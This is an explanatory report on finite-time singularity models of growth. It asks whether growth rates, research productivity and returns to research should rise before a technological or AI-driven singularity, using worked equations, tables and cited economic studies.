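# Should Increasing Returns Appear Before a Growth Singularity? What the Models Predict and What the Data Show

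## Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the question it raises

A finite-time singularity is a date at which some quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. Models with such singularities appear in physics, demography, finance and the economics of growth. They share a feedback mechanism in which the quantity grows proportionally faster as it gets larger. For example, more people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming make it possible to feed more people.

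Interest in the subject has returned because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that automating the rest could compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. The standard equations for this loop reach infinity at a finite date if the feedback is strong enough. If technology were on such a path, what should growth rates, the pace of innovation and the returns to research look like before that date?

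### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A stand for the growing quantity, which might be a population, an economy's output or a level of technology. One equation covers the main cases:

dA/dt = k · A^p

The left side is the speed at which A increases, and k is a constant. The exponent p determines how strongly that speed depends on the current size of A. With p = 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. With p = 1, the speed is proportional to A, as in a savings account at a fixed interest rate, and growth is exponential. With p above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date.

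The growth rate g is the proportional increase per year, which is the speed divided by the size, or k · A^(p−1). As a process gets larger, g falls if growth is linear, stays constant if it is exponential and rises if it is hyperbolic.

Doubling times make the difference easy to see. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, imagine a population of two that starts growing at 2% a year, with the growth rate doubling every time the population doubles. The last column of the table follows their example, and the other columns start from the same population and growth rate.

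| Population | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 50 years | 34.7 years | 34.7 years |
| 4 to 8 | 100 years | 34.7 years | 17.3 years |
| 8 to 16 | 200 years | 34.7 years | 8.7 years |
| 16 to 32 | 400 years | 34.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 32 to 64 | 800 years | 34.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | 69.3 years |

The bottom row is the singularity. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the length of the first. (The example is slightly artificial, because the growth rate jumps at each doubling. If it rises smoothly in proportion to the population, which is the case p = 2, the doublings take 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, and the date falls at year 50.)

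The total time is finite if each doubling takes any fixed fraction below one of the time the last one took, not just half. In the equation above, that fraction is 2^−(p−1). Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI does all AI research and the returns to that research stay at the average of some recent estimates. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many fit into 19 months. An exponent of 1.01 also produces a singularity, but with a starting growth rate of 2% a year the singularity is 5,000 years away, and for most of that time nobody could tell the curve from an exponential.

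Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a finite date. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called superexponential, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind of it. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example of another kind, in which some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the measure has a finite value on every future date. Evidence that growth is accelerating is therefore not by itself evidence of a singularity.

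### What modellers take the infinity to mean

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes the quantity will actually become infinite. The usual view is that the model must stop matching reality before the date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, compares the infinity in long-run economic models with the failure of classical physics near the speed of light. In both cases, the equations hold within a certain range of conditions, and outside it some factor they leave out starts to matter. One such factor is the time innovations take to spread, which the equations treat as zero. For AI, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some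 problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

Economists have mostly avoided such models. Roodman quotes Robert Solow, whose own growth model settles to a constant rate. Solow did not object to a quantity that eventually passes every bound, but thought it a very different claim that it would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". The best-known forecast of this type has now expired. It came from a 1960 paper that half-jokingly predicted an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026.

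Sornette and Cauwels draw the opposite lesson from the same absurdity. They find the date on which the equations stop having a solution useful because it marks roughly when the current pattern has to end. They apply this to financial bubbles. By their account, Sornette's group saw faster-than-exponential growth in US house prices and warned in June 2005 that the market would change radically by mid-2006. Prices peaked early in 2006. One success, chosen by the forecasters themselves, is weak evidence for the method, but it shows how they treat acceleration as evidence that a trend will end.

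That run-up is the only part of a hyperbola that anyone can check, and it may also be the part that matters. Ord notes that a hyperbola could fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the growth happens in that time.

### A date and a ceiling

"Finite limit" here can mean either the date at which the curve reaches infinity (a vertical asymptote) or a ceiling that the quantity approaches but cannot pass (a horizontal asymptote).

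The standard example of growth that meets a ceiling is sheep on an island, such as those that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800, which Sornette and Cauwels mention. The flock grows exponentially at first, but growth slows and then stops as it nears the number that the island can feed, tracing an S-shaped curve. Because the growth rate falls on the way to a ceiling but rises on the way to a singularity, the two should in principle be easy to tell apart.

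An S-curve can turn into a hyperbola. Johansen and Sornette start from the S-curve equation, in which a population N grows at a speed proportional to N · (K − N), where K is the ceiling. They then let technology raise the ceiling as the population grows. If K rises more than in proportion to N, the room for growth never runs out, and the equation becomes hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity. A hyperbola can also be the early part of a curve that later flattens. Chan and colleagues expect this of AI, since progress must eventually meet physical limits.

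Whether growth reaches infinity can depend as much on the measure as on the process. Ord considers a machine that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. If its average time between failures goes to infinity on some date, the percentage of answers it gets right only reaches 100% on that date. Ord concludes that some measures of AI ability could go to infinity without the system becoming unlimited in any interesting sense.

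### Research effort and what it produces

Asking about returns to research requires defining its input and output. The input is research effort, written S. In most of the economy, that means researchers, whose numbers economists usually adjust for differences in skill or pay.

In AI research, computing power is an input as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates three uses of it. Training compute creates a model, experimental compute tests ideas for better ones, and inference compute runs the finished model, which can substitute for human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and that a model needs roughly 500,000 to do a day of research work. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a factor of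 ten of uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes future models that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

Counting researchers also has limits. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as the usual models imply, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore distinguishes efficiency (how much work a given amount of computing power can do) from capability (which tasks AI can do at all).

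Research produces better technology, which has no natural unit. For a whole economy, the usual proxy is total factor productivity, the ratio of output to the combined inputs of labour and capital. Its growth is the part of output growth that measured inputs do not account for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in the US private business sector in 2025, output rose by 2.6%, combined inputs by 1.7% and total factor productivity by 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Some of that productivity growth comes from sources other than technology, which the Bureau says include economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between uses.

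For AI the closest equivalent is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency doubles when a new method needs half as much. Training a model and running it can each become more efficient, and one can improve without the other. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, though Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

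Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, g/S. It differs from total factor productivity, which is a level of technology. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) write long-run growth as the product of research effort and research productivity. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than one eighteenth of its early-1970s level.

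### Should returns already be rising?

If technology is heading for a vertical asymptote, it seems natural to expect increasing returns to appear beforehand. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upward. Kendiukhov (2020) suggests in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that this bend can be a sign of an approaching singularity.

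In Kendiukhov's own basic model, however, the sign comes very late. Human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it matches them, and from then on AI does the engineering. In his example, humans start out 100 times ahead and AI doubles every 18 months, so the graph is perfectly straight for ten years and the singularity follows about two years later. The numbers and the sudden handover are only illustrations. Kendiukhov thinks a gradual handover is more likely, with some acceleration visible before AI catches up. Still, a straight line up to today is compatible with his model.

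A further difficulty is that "increasing returns" can mean any of three things:

- **More progress per researcher.** Research productivity, g/S, is rising.
- **A rising growth rate.** Technology improves by a larger percentage each year than the year before, however many people it takes.
- **A returns ratio above 1.** The returns ratio, written r, is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of cumulative research effort buys. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. If it doubles and technology improves fourfold, r is 2; if technology improves by only 41%, which is half a doubling, r is 0.5.

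The threshold of 1 comes from the feedback loop. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles this workforce, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it declines.

These measures can disagree. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and some years later 2,000 researchers improve it by 6% a year. The growth rate has risen, but progress per researcher has fallen by 40%. Something similar happened with Moore's Law, where the growth rate held steady for decades while research productivity fell sharply. Bloom and colleagues explain that growing research effort made up the difference.

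The returns ratio need not move with either of the other two measures. A value above 1 need not produce any acceleration while humans do the research, because better technology does not automatically add human researchers. With a value below 1, growth can still rise for years if companies hire people and buy chips fast enough. In Roodman's models of the whole economy, output can explode even while ideas are getting harder to find. The idea production function, the equation that gives the speed of technological progress from research effort and the technology already reached, determines which of the three measures must rise before a singularity and which can keep falling until it occurs.

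## Theory: which returns must rise and which may fall

Most economic models of research use some version of this idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and S is research effort. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time, and β determines how much harder each further 1% improvement becomes as technology advances.

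### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. The economist Charles Jones argues in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) that some of the extra researchers will duplicate what others are already doing, which is a reason to expect λ to be below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. A value above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive. The mathematics allows this, but Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1.

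Past discoveries help later research by giving researchers better knowledge and tools, but they also hinder it by using up the easiest ideas. Jones compares the second effect to fishing in a pond, where each fish caught makes the next one harder to catch. Tadepalli's examples of easy ideas already used up in AI research are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

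The exponent β is the net result. Each 1% improvement takes the same effort as the last if β is zero, less if it is negative, and more if it is positive. Assuming that λ is 1, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 0.2 for Moore's Law and about 3 for the US economy as a whole. To keep growth steady at these values, the chip industry needs about 15% more researchers each time chip density doubles, and the US economy needs about eight times as many each time its productivity doubles.

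Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, and dividing again by S gives research productivity:

g = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

g/S = δ · S^(λ−1) · A^(−β)

What these formulas predict depends on the sign of β and on what makes research effort grow.

### From Romer to Jones

The equation came out of a disagreement over whether β is zero. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) treated technology as a stock of designs. A design takes effort to create once, and then any number of people, including other researchers, can use it at the same time. An engineer today therefore achieves more than an equally educated engineer of a century ago. Romer assumed that this advantage grows exactly in proportion to the stock of designs, so λ = 1 and β = 0. The growth rate is then δ · S, and research productivity is constant.

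Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that growth would slow if existing designs helped researchers any less. He defended the assumption partly because it was convenient and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

Romer's model also held the supply of skilled people fixed. If the number of researchers instead grows by a steady percentage each year, his equation implies that the growth rate of technology rises exponentially, as Jones points out in *Growth* (1998). Technology then grows superexponentially but without a finite-time singularity, because the number of researchers, and therefore the growth rate, is finite at every date.

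Jones (1995) compared this prediction with data from four rich countries. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Total factor productivity growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in Japan and France. For Romer's equation to hold, some other factor would have had to offset the exponential increase in research, and Jones found it hard to think of one.

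Later the same year, Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) proposed a version of Romer's model that fits this evidence by letting β be positive. The number of researchers can then rise without growth accelerating, because each further percent of progress requires more researchers.

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others explained the same data while keeping β at zero. In their models, which Jones reviews, a larger population supports more kinds of product, so researchers spread out over more product lines and the number working on each stays the same. Research productivity falls for the whole economy even though no single product has become harder to improve. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly, economic growth accelerates, as in Romer's version. Still, these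 models show that economy-wide figures alone cannot establish that β is positive. That requires data on individual technologies, which Bloom and colleagues collected.

### When research effort is fixed

If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so growth accelerates only if β is negative. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that this requires 1% more technology to speed up progress by more than 1%. They note that the effect is well below 1% in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

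If β is −0.5, for example, the growth rate doubles every time technology quadruples. If technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, the singularity comes at year 20. By year 15, technology is 16 times its starting level and growing by 40% a year. Since the number of researchers is the same as at the start, research productivity has quadrupled.

People who expect increasing returns before a singularity seem to have in mind a world where knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge, and where both the growth rate and progress per researcher rise until the singularity.

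### When effort grows for outside reasons

Now let β be positive, and let research effort grow by a steady n per year for reasons that have nothing to do with technology, such as population growth. The growing workforce raises the growth rate by a proportion λn each year. Meanwhile, advancing technology makes ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by a proportion βg. The two effects cancel when

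g = λn/β

If growth is faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than research effort increases, so growth slows, and it speeds up again if it falls below this rate. Technology therefore settles into exponential growth with no singularity. Research productivity then falls by n per year, because the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers keeps rising.

With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and effort growing by 5% a year, technology grows by 10% a year indefinitely. By year 15, technology has grown to 4.5 times its starting level and effort to 2.1 times, while research productivity has fallen to 47% of its starting level.

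An economy can stay above this long-run rate for decades. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more education, better use of people and resources, and a rising share of people doing research, none of which can continue forever. Steady growth over a lifetime therefore doesn't prove that an economy has settled at its long-run rate.

Jones also shows that if the number of researchers shrinks, as it might with low birth rates, technology approaches a ceiling. In the example, if growth starts at 10% a year and research effort falls by 5% a year, technology never quite reaches four times its starting level.

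### When effort grows with technology

In the remaining case, better technology increases research effort. Let S be proportional to A^η, where η (eta) is the percentage by which effort rises when technology improves by 1%.

Michael Kremer modelled one version of this loop, between farming and population, in 1993. In another version, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Here η is 1 because the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to their efficiency. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this version, with research effort equal to computing power multiplied by its efficiency.

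Putting A^η in place of S gives

g proportional to A^(λη−β)

dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λη−β)

The second line has the form dA/dt = k · A^p, with a feedback exponent of

p = 1 + λη − β

A finite-time singularity requires p above 1, so λη must be greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λη is smaller, growth slows down.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up feedback loops. Existing technology affects further progress directly, with strength 1 − β, and indirectly, by making AI better at research, with strength λη. Growth accelerates if these strengths sum to more than 1. Even if the direct loop is too weak to sustain exponential growth, the indirect loop can make up the difference. Ideas may therefore get harder to find all the way to a singularity, as long as research effort grows quickly enough.

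### Why research productivity can fall all the way

Dividing the growth rate by research effort, which is proportional to A^η, gives

g/S proportional to A^(η(λ−1)−β)

If λ is at most 1, η(λ−1) is zero or negative, so subtracting a positive β makes the exponent negative. Research productivity therefore falls whenever technology improves, and goes to zero as technology goes to infinity.

The growth rate still rises, because effort increases by a larger factor than productivity falls.

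For a worked example, take λ = 1, β = 0.5 and η = 1, so that p is 1.5. Let technology and effort both start at 1, with technology growing by 10% a year at first. The equation is then dA/dt = 0.1 · A^1.5, and its solution is

A = 1/(1 − t/20)²

where t is the time in years. The denominator reaches zero at year 20.

| Year | Technology | Research effort | Growth rate | Research productivity (start = 1) |
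|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 13% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 19 | 400 | 400 | 200% | 0.05 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The first four doublings of technology take 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1 years. Research productivity falls linearly by 5% of its initial value each year, reaching zero after 20 years.

Technology follows exactly the same curve here as it did with fixed effort and a β of −0.5, so the growth rate is the same in every year and the singularity falls on the same date. Yet by year 15 research productivity has quadrupled in the fixed-effort example and fallen to a quarter of its initial level in this one. The record of technology alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two examples.

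Research productivity also falls further here than it did when effort grew by 5% a year for outside reasons, where it was still at 47% in year 15. Both examples start with 10% growth and have the same λ and β. A steep fall in progress per researcher may therefore only mean that research effort has grown a great deal, so it is not evidence against a coming singularity.

### What counts as effort

The result holds only if S includes all research work, whether people or machines do it. In the AI version of the example, the number of chips stays constant, so growth per chip quadruples by year 15 while growth per unit of research work falls to a quarter. Similarly, if a company's human staff stays constant while AI systems supply the extra work, progress per employee rises with the growth rate. Dividing by the number of employees would then show increasing returns, even though returns to all the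 work done are diminishing.

Returns can also rise or fall depending on whether progress is measured in absolute amounts or percentages. In the example, technology gains 6.4 units a year at year 15, compared with 0.1 at the start. That is 64 times the gain for 16 times the effort, so each unit of effort adds four times as much technology as before. It adds a smaller percentage only because the level of technology is so much higher.

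Research productivity in the strict sense can rise before a singularity only if the exponent η(λ−1) − β is positive, which is a demanding condition. If β is 0.5 and η is 1, λ must exceed 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers would have to nearly triple the pace of progress. If λ is 1, β must be negative. If λ is 1 and β is zero, as Romer assumed, research productivity stays constant while growth accelerates.

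### When machines do only part of the research

So far S has been a single quantity, as if human and AI work were interchangeable. Jones looks at what happens if machines can do only a share α (alpha) of research tasks. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy has more machines to use in research. While α is below β, technology grows in the long run at a rate of

g = n/(β − α)

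where n is population growth. Jones's example has β at two-thirds. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year with no automation, by 3% once machines do a third of research tasks, and by 6% once they do half. Beyond two-thirds, there is a finite-time singularity. In this model, then, growth should rise noticeably while people still do much of the research. Research productivity falls throughout if effort includes both machines and people.

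Jones notes that computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for decades, yet US growth has not risen. Perhaps growth would have fallen without them. Another possible explanation is that research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks only people can do hold back the rest.

Tadepalli builds that dependence into a model of AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. Better AI technology makes each chip do more research work and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The slower of these two improvements determines how fast effective research effort grows in the long run. There is a singularity only if both outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This bottleneck effectively lowers η and can prevent the singularity. The result about research productivity still holds, because the exponent remains negative when η is lower.

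### The returns ratio and the feedback exponent

The returns ratio r (doublings of technology per doubling of cumulative research effort) follows from the same equation. Jones shows that A^β rises in step with the total research done so far, after an adjustment for duplicated work. With no duplication, doubling that total multiplies technology by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings. Duplication reduces the number, and over a long period of steadily growing effort it comes to

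r = λ/β

In the worked example, r is 2. The starting technology took the equivalent of 20 years' work at the initial level of effort, and the next 15 years add the equivalent of 60 more. Cumulative effort therefore doubles twice, from 20 to 80, while technology doubles four times, a 16-fold rise.

Jones's estimates of β imply an r of about 5 for Moore's Law and about one-third for the US economy. Although r for Moore's Law is far above 1, growth in chip density did not accelerate, because denser chips did not bring a proportional increase in the number of people designing them.

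Even in a closed loop, 1 is the right threshold for r only if doubling technology also doubles research effort. In general, r multiplied by η must be above 1, where η is the number of times research effort doubles for each doubling of technology. We need η because, as Tadepalli points out, technology has no natural unit. Someone who measured it by A² instead of A would count twice as many doublings, so r would double, η would halve, and their product would stay the same. When algorithmic efficiency is measured by how many AI researchers a chip can run, η is 1 by definition. A threshold of 1 therefore makes sense for estimates of r in AI research, but not for comparing chip density with national productivity.

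The feedback exponent p contains different information. When η is 1, the two are related by

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Either r or p is enough to tell whether there will be a singularity, because r is above 1 exactly when p is. Calculating when it will come requires p. The singularity comes after 1/(g₀(p−1)) years, where g₀ is the starting growth rate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5, so if growth starts at 10% a year, the singularity comes after 20 years. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, r is still 2, but p is 1.2 and the singularity comes after 50 years.

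Notation varies between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent called p here. This report's r and p are easy to confuse because they cross 1 together when η = 1, but putting the value of r into a formula for p, or the reverse, gives the wrong date. Jones's older papers write φ for 1 − β, so Romer's assumption appears there as φ = 1.

If β is negative, λ/β is also negative and no longer describes the returns. A finite amount of research can then take technology to infinity, so each doubling of cumulative effort produces more doublings of technology than the one before.

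The table gives the predictions for values of λ up to 1.

| Source of research effort | Singularity? | Growth rate | Research effort | Research productivity | Returns ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with β negative | Yes | Rises to infinity | Constant | Rises to infinity | λ/β does not apply; returns rise without limit |
| Grows by n a year for outside reasons, with β positive | No | Settles at λn/β | Grows steadily | Falls by n a year | Any positive value |
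| Grows with technology, with β positive and λη above β | Yes | Rises to infinity | Rises to infinity | Falls to zero | Above 1/η (above 1 if η is 1) |
| Grows with technology, with β positive and λη below β | No | Falls towards zero | Grows more and more slowly | Falls towards zero | Below 1/η (below 1 if η is 1) |

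## Theory: how early the acceleration shows, and what ceilings and delays do to it

A growth rate that eventually goes to infinity can rise for decades too slowly for anyone to notice. Every real process also has a limit, and a delay between an improvement and its effect on further research, but the equations used so far include neither.

### A straight line to zero

If dA/dt = k · A^p, the growth rate is g = k · A^(p−1), so every 1% rise in A raises g by about (p−1)%. Since A grows at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate (p−1)g:

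dg/dt = (p−1) · g²

It follows that the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, changes by the same amount every year:

d(1/g)/dt = −(p−1)

With p above 1, a graph of 1/g is a straight line sloping down, and the singularity falls on the date when the line reaches zero. Counting back from that date gives

g = 1/((p−1) · years left)

If p = 2 and growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away. Growth is only 2.5% after 10 years, 5% after 30 and 20% after 45. For any value of p, the growth rate rises by a ninth in the first tenth of the remaining time and doubles only once half of it has passed.

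Noise can easily hide a change this small. In the example, growth averages 2.2% in the first decade and 2.9% in the second, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. If annual growth typically strays from its trend by 2 points, chance alone will often produce a gap of 0.9 points between two decades.

The reciprocal also helps distinguish kinds of acceleration. It stays flat if growth is exponential and rises if growth is slower than that. In the worked example with p = 1.5, where growth went from 10% to 13%, 20% and 40% at five-year intervals, the reciprocals are 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5, which fall in a straight line that reaches zero at year 20. For growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive months, the reciprocals are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, which follow a curve that flattens as it falls and never reaches zero.

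A short stretch of falling reciprocals is weak evidence of a coming singularity, however. In the earlier example, where research effort grows by 5% a year for outside reasons, technology growth that starts at 2% reaches 2.9% after ten years and 4% after twenty, and eventually levels off at 10%. For about the first 30 years, growth is faster than in the hyperbolic example, which also starts at 2% but has a singularity in year 50. An observer with only the first 20 years of data would wrongly pick the example that levels off as the more explosive.

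### Growth under a ceiling

To add a ceiling K, multiply the speed by the share of the room that is still left:

dA/dt = k · A^p · (1 − A/K)

The growth rate becomes

g = k · A^(p−1) · (1 − A/K)

As A rises, the feedback term A^(p−1) pushes the growth rate up and the bracket pulls it down. The two effects cancel at

A = K(p−1)/p

The growth rate rises up to that level and then falls. It peaks halfway to the ceiling when p = 2, a third of the way when p = 1.5, and an eleventh of the way when p = 1.1. If p is 1 or less, the growth rate never rises.

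If the finite limit is a ceiling, growth rates do not necessarily rise before technology reaches it. They rise only if the feedback exponent is above 1 and technology is still well short of the limit. Growth slows near the ceiling whatever the exponent.

People often miss this because a curve can steepen while its growth rate falls. In the ordinary S-curve, where p = 1, the number of units added each year increases until the halfway point, even though the percentage growth rate falls from the start.

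The table shows growth rates for p = 2, starting at 2% a year, with no ceiling and with ceilings at 100 times and 4 times the starting level.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100 | Ceiling at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 10% | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| 45 | 20% | 16% | 2.0% |
| 50 | infinite | 45% | 1.6% |
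| 55 | – | 0.1% | 1.2% |

With the distant ceiling, growth looks just like the approach to a singularity for 40 years. It peaks at about 50% in year 51, and less than three years later technology is within 1% of its limit. Data from the period of acceleration are therefore little help in estimating how high a distant ceiling is. With the near ceiling, growth peaks at 2.7% in year 29, an acceleration that ordinary fluctuations would hide.

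Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI well below the limits of intelligence itself, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information available in training data. Such limits apply to a particular way of building AI, and a new way could raise them. Growth would then speed up again after slowing.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) simulates AI research that becomes harder as capability nears such a limit. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale from today (0) to the limit (1). Without feedback from AI to AI research, his model takes 24 years to reach 0.5 and 96 years to reach 0.8. With moderate feedback, it takes 13 years to reach 0.5 and 25 to reach 0.8. With very strong feedback, it takes 4.5 years and just under 5. In the moderate case, the feedback stops being strong enough to amplify itself before capability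 reaches 0.5, but the lead it created over the case without feedback remains. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes, so these times are not forecasts.

### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

The equation with A^p has a peculiarity that matters for reading data. In it, any growth that keeps accelerating ends in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens when the speed of progress is some other function of the level, f(A):

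dA/dt = f(A)

If technology is advancing by 50 units a year, the next unit takes a fiftieth of a year. In general, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the total time to infinity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from today's level upwards

There is a singularity if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive throughout, so that progress never stops. Superexponential growth only requires f(A) to increase more than in proportion to A.

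The function A · log(A) falls between the two conditions. Here the growth rate is log(A), so each doubling of technology adds the same amount to the growth rate. Doubling times then shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Unlike the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, these fractions add up to infinity, so technology never becomes infinite in a finite time. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. A graph of 1/g falls by the same percentage every year instead of the same amount.

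Ord thinks such a function could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. But when feedback is instantaneous, only a narrow range of functions gives superexponential growth without a singularity. Even A · log(A)² is enough for a singularity, and if ideas got even slightly harder to find, growth would be slower than exponential.

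### Feedback that arrives in steps

In AI research, feedback is not instantaneous. A model helps to design its successor, the company trains and tests the successor, and only then can the successor help with the next one. Let A₀ be the level of the first model and Aₙ the level after n trips around this loop. Instead of a continuous equation, we then have

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

No choice of f produces a singularity after a finite number of trips, because each trip adds a finite amount to a finite number. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version of this equation reaches infinity after one year. The version with steps, where each trip takes a year, goes as follows.

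| Year | Level | Gain in the past year | Average doubling time | Time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7-fold | 4.3 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 2.2 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 1.1 months | 12 months |

This is extraordinarily fast growth, and its doubling time is heading for zero. It still has no singularity.

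What could produce one is a shorter loop. Ord calls the time for one trip the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. The same sums apply as for doubling times: generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on let infinitely many trips fit into two years, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not. Ord's theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions both hold:

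- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The level of technology passes every bound as the number of trips increases.

The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many trips happen before any given date, so technology is still finite on that date. If technology stays below some bound, no number of trips takes it to infinity. If the generation times have a finite sum and technology has no upper bound, infinitely many trips happen before a certain date, and they carry technology past every finite level.

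Progress per trip has surprisingly little effect on whether a singularity occurs. In one of Ord's examples, generation times shrink as 1/n and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write down, but there is no singularity. In another, generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth trip adds just 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in about a century if the first trip takes a year.

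An early model of runaway computing fits the theorem. As Ord recounts it, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI systems did all the work of doubling computer speeds. Each doubling would make the AI systems twice as fast and so halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, speeds would become infinite after four. The argument assumes that every step of chip development, including building factories, speeds up with the computers.

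### What to measure: the length of the loop

Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of superexponential growth but not of a singularity. To tell whether growth is heading for a singularity, one would want to know how long it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next, whether this time is falling, and how far it can fall. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report this time, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training on large amounts of data) and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

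He doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. The fastest of these improvement loops improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains unless the slower ones also advance.

Suppose that the first trip takes a year, and that each trip doubles A and takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum trip time, the singularity comes after ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, the acceleration stops after about nine years and 24 doublings. Growth then becomes exponential again, with A doubling every month, or multiplying by about 4,000 a year. A minimum generation time rules out the singularity, but people living through such fast growth would hardly notice the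 limit.

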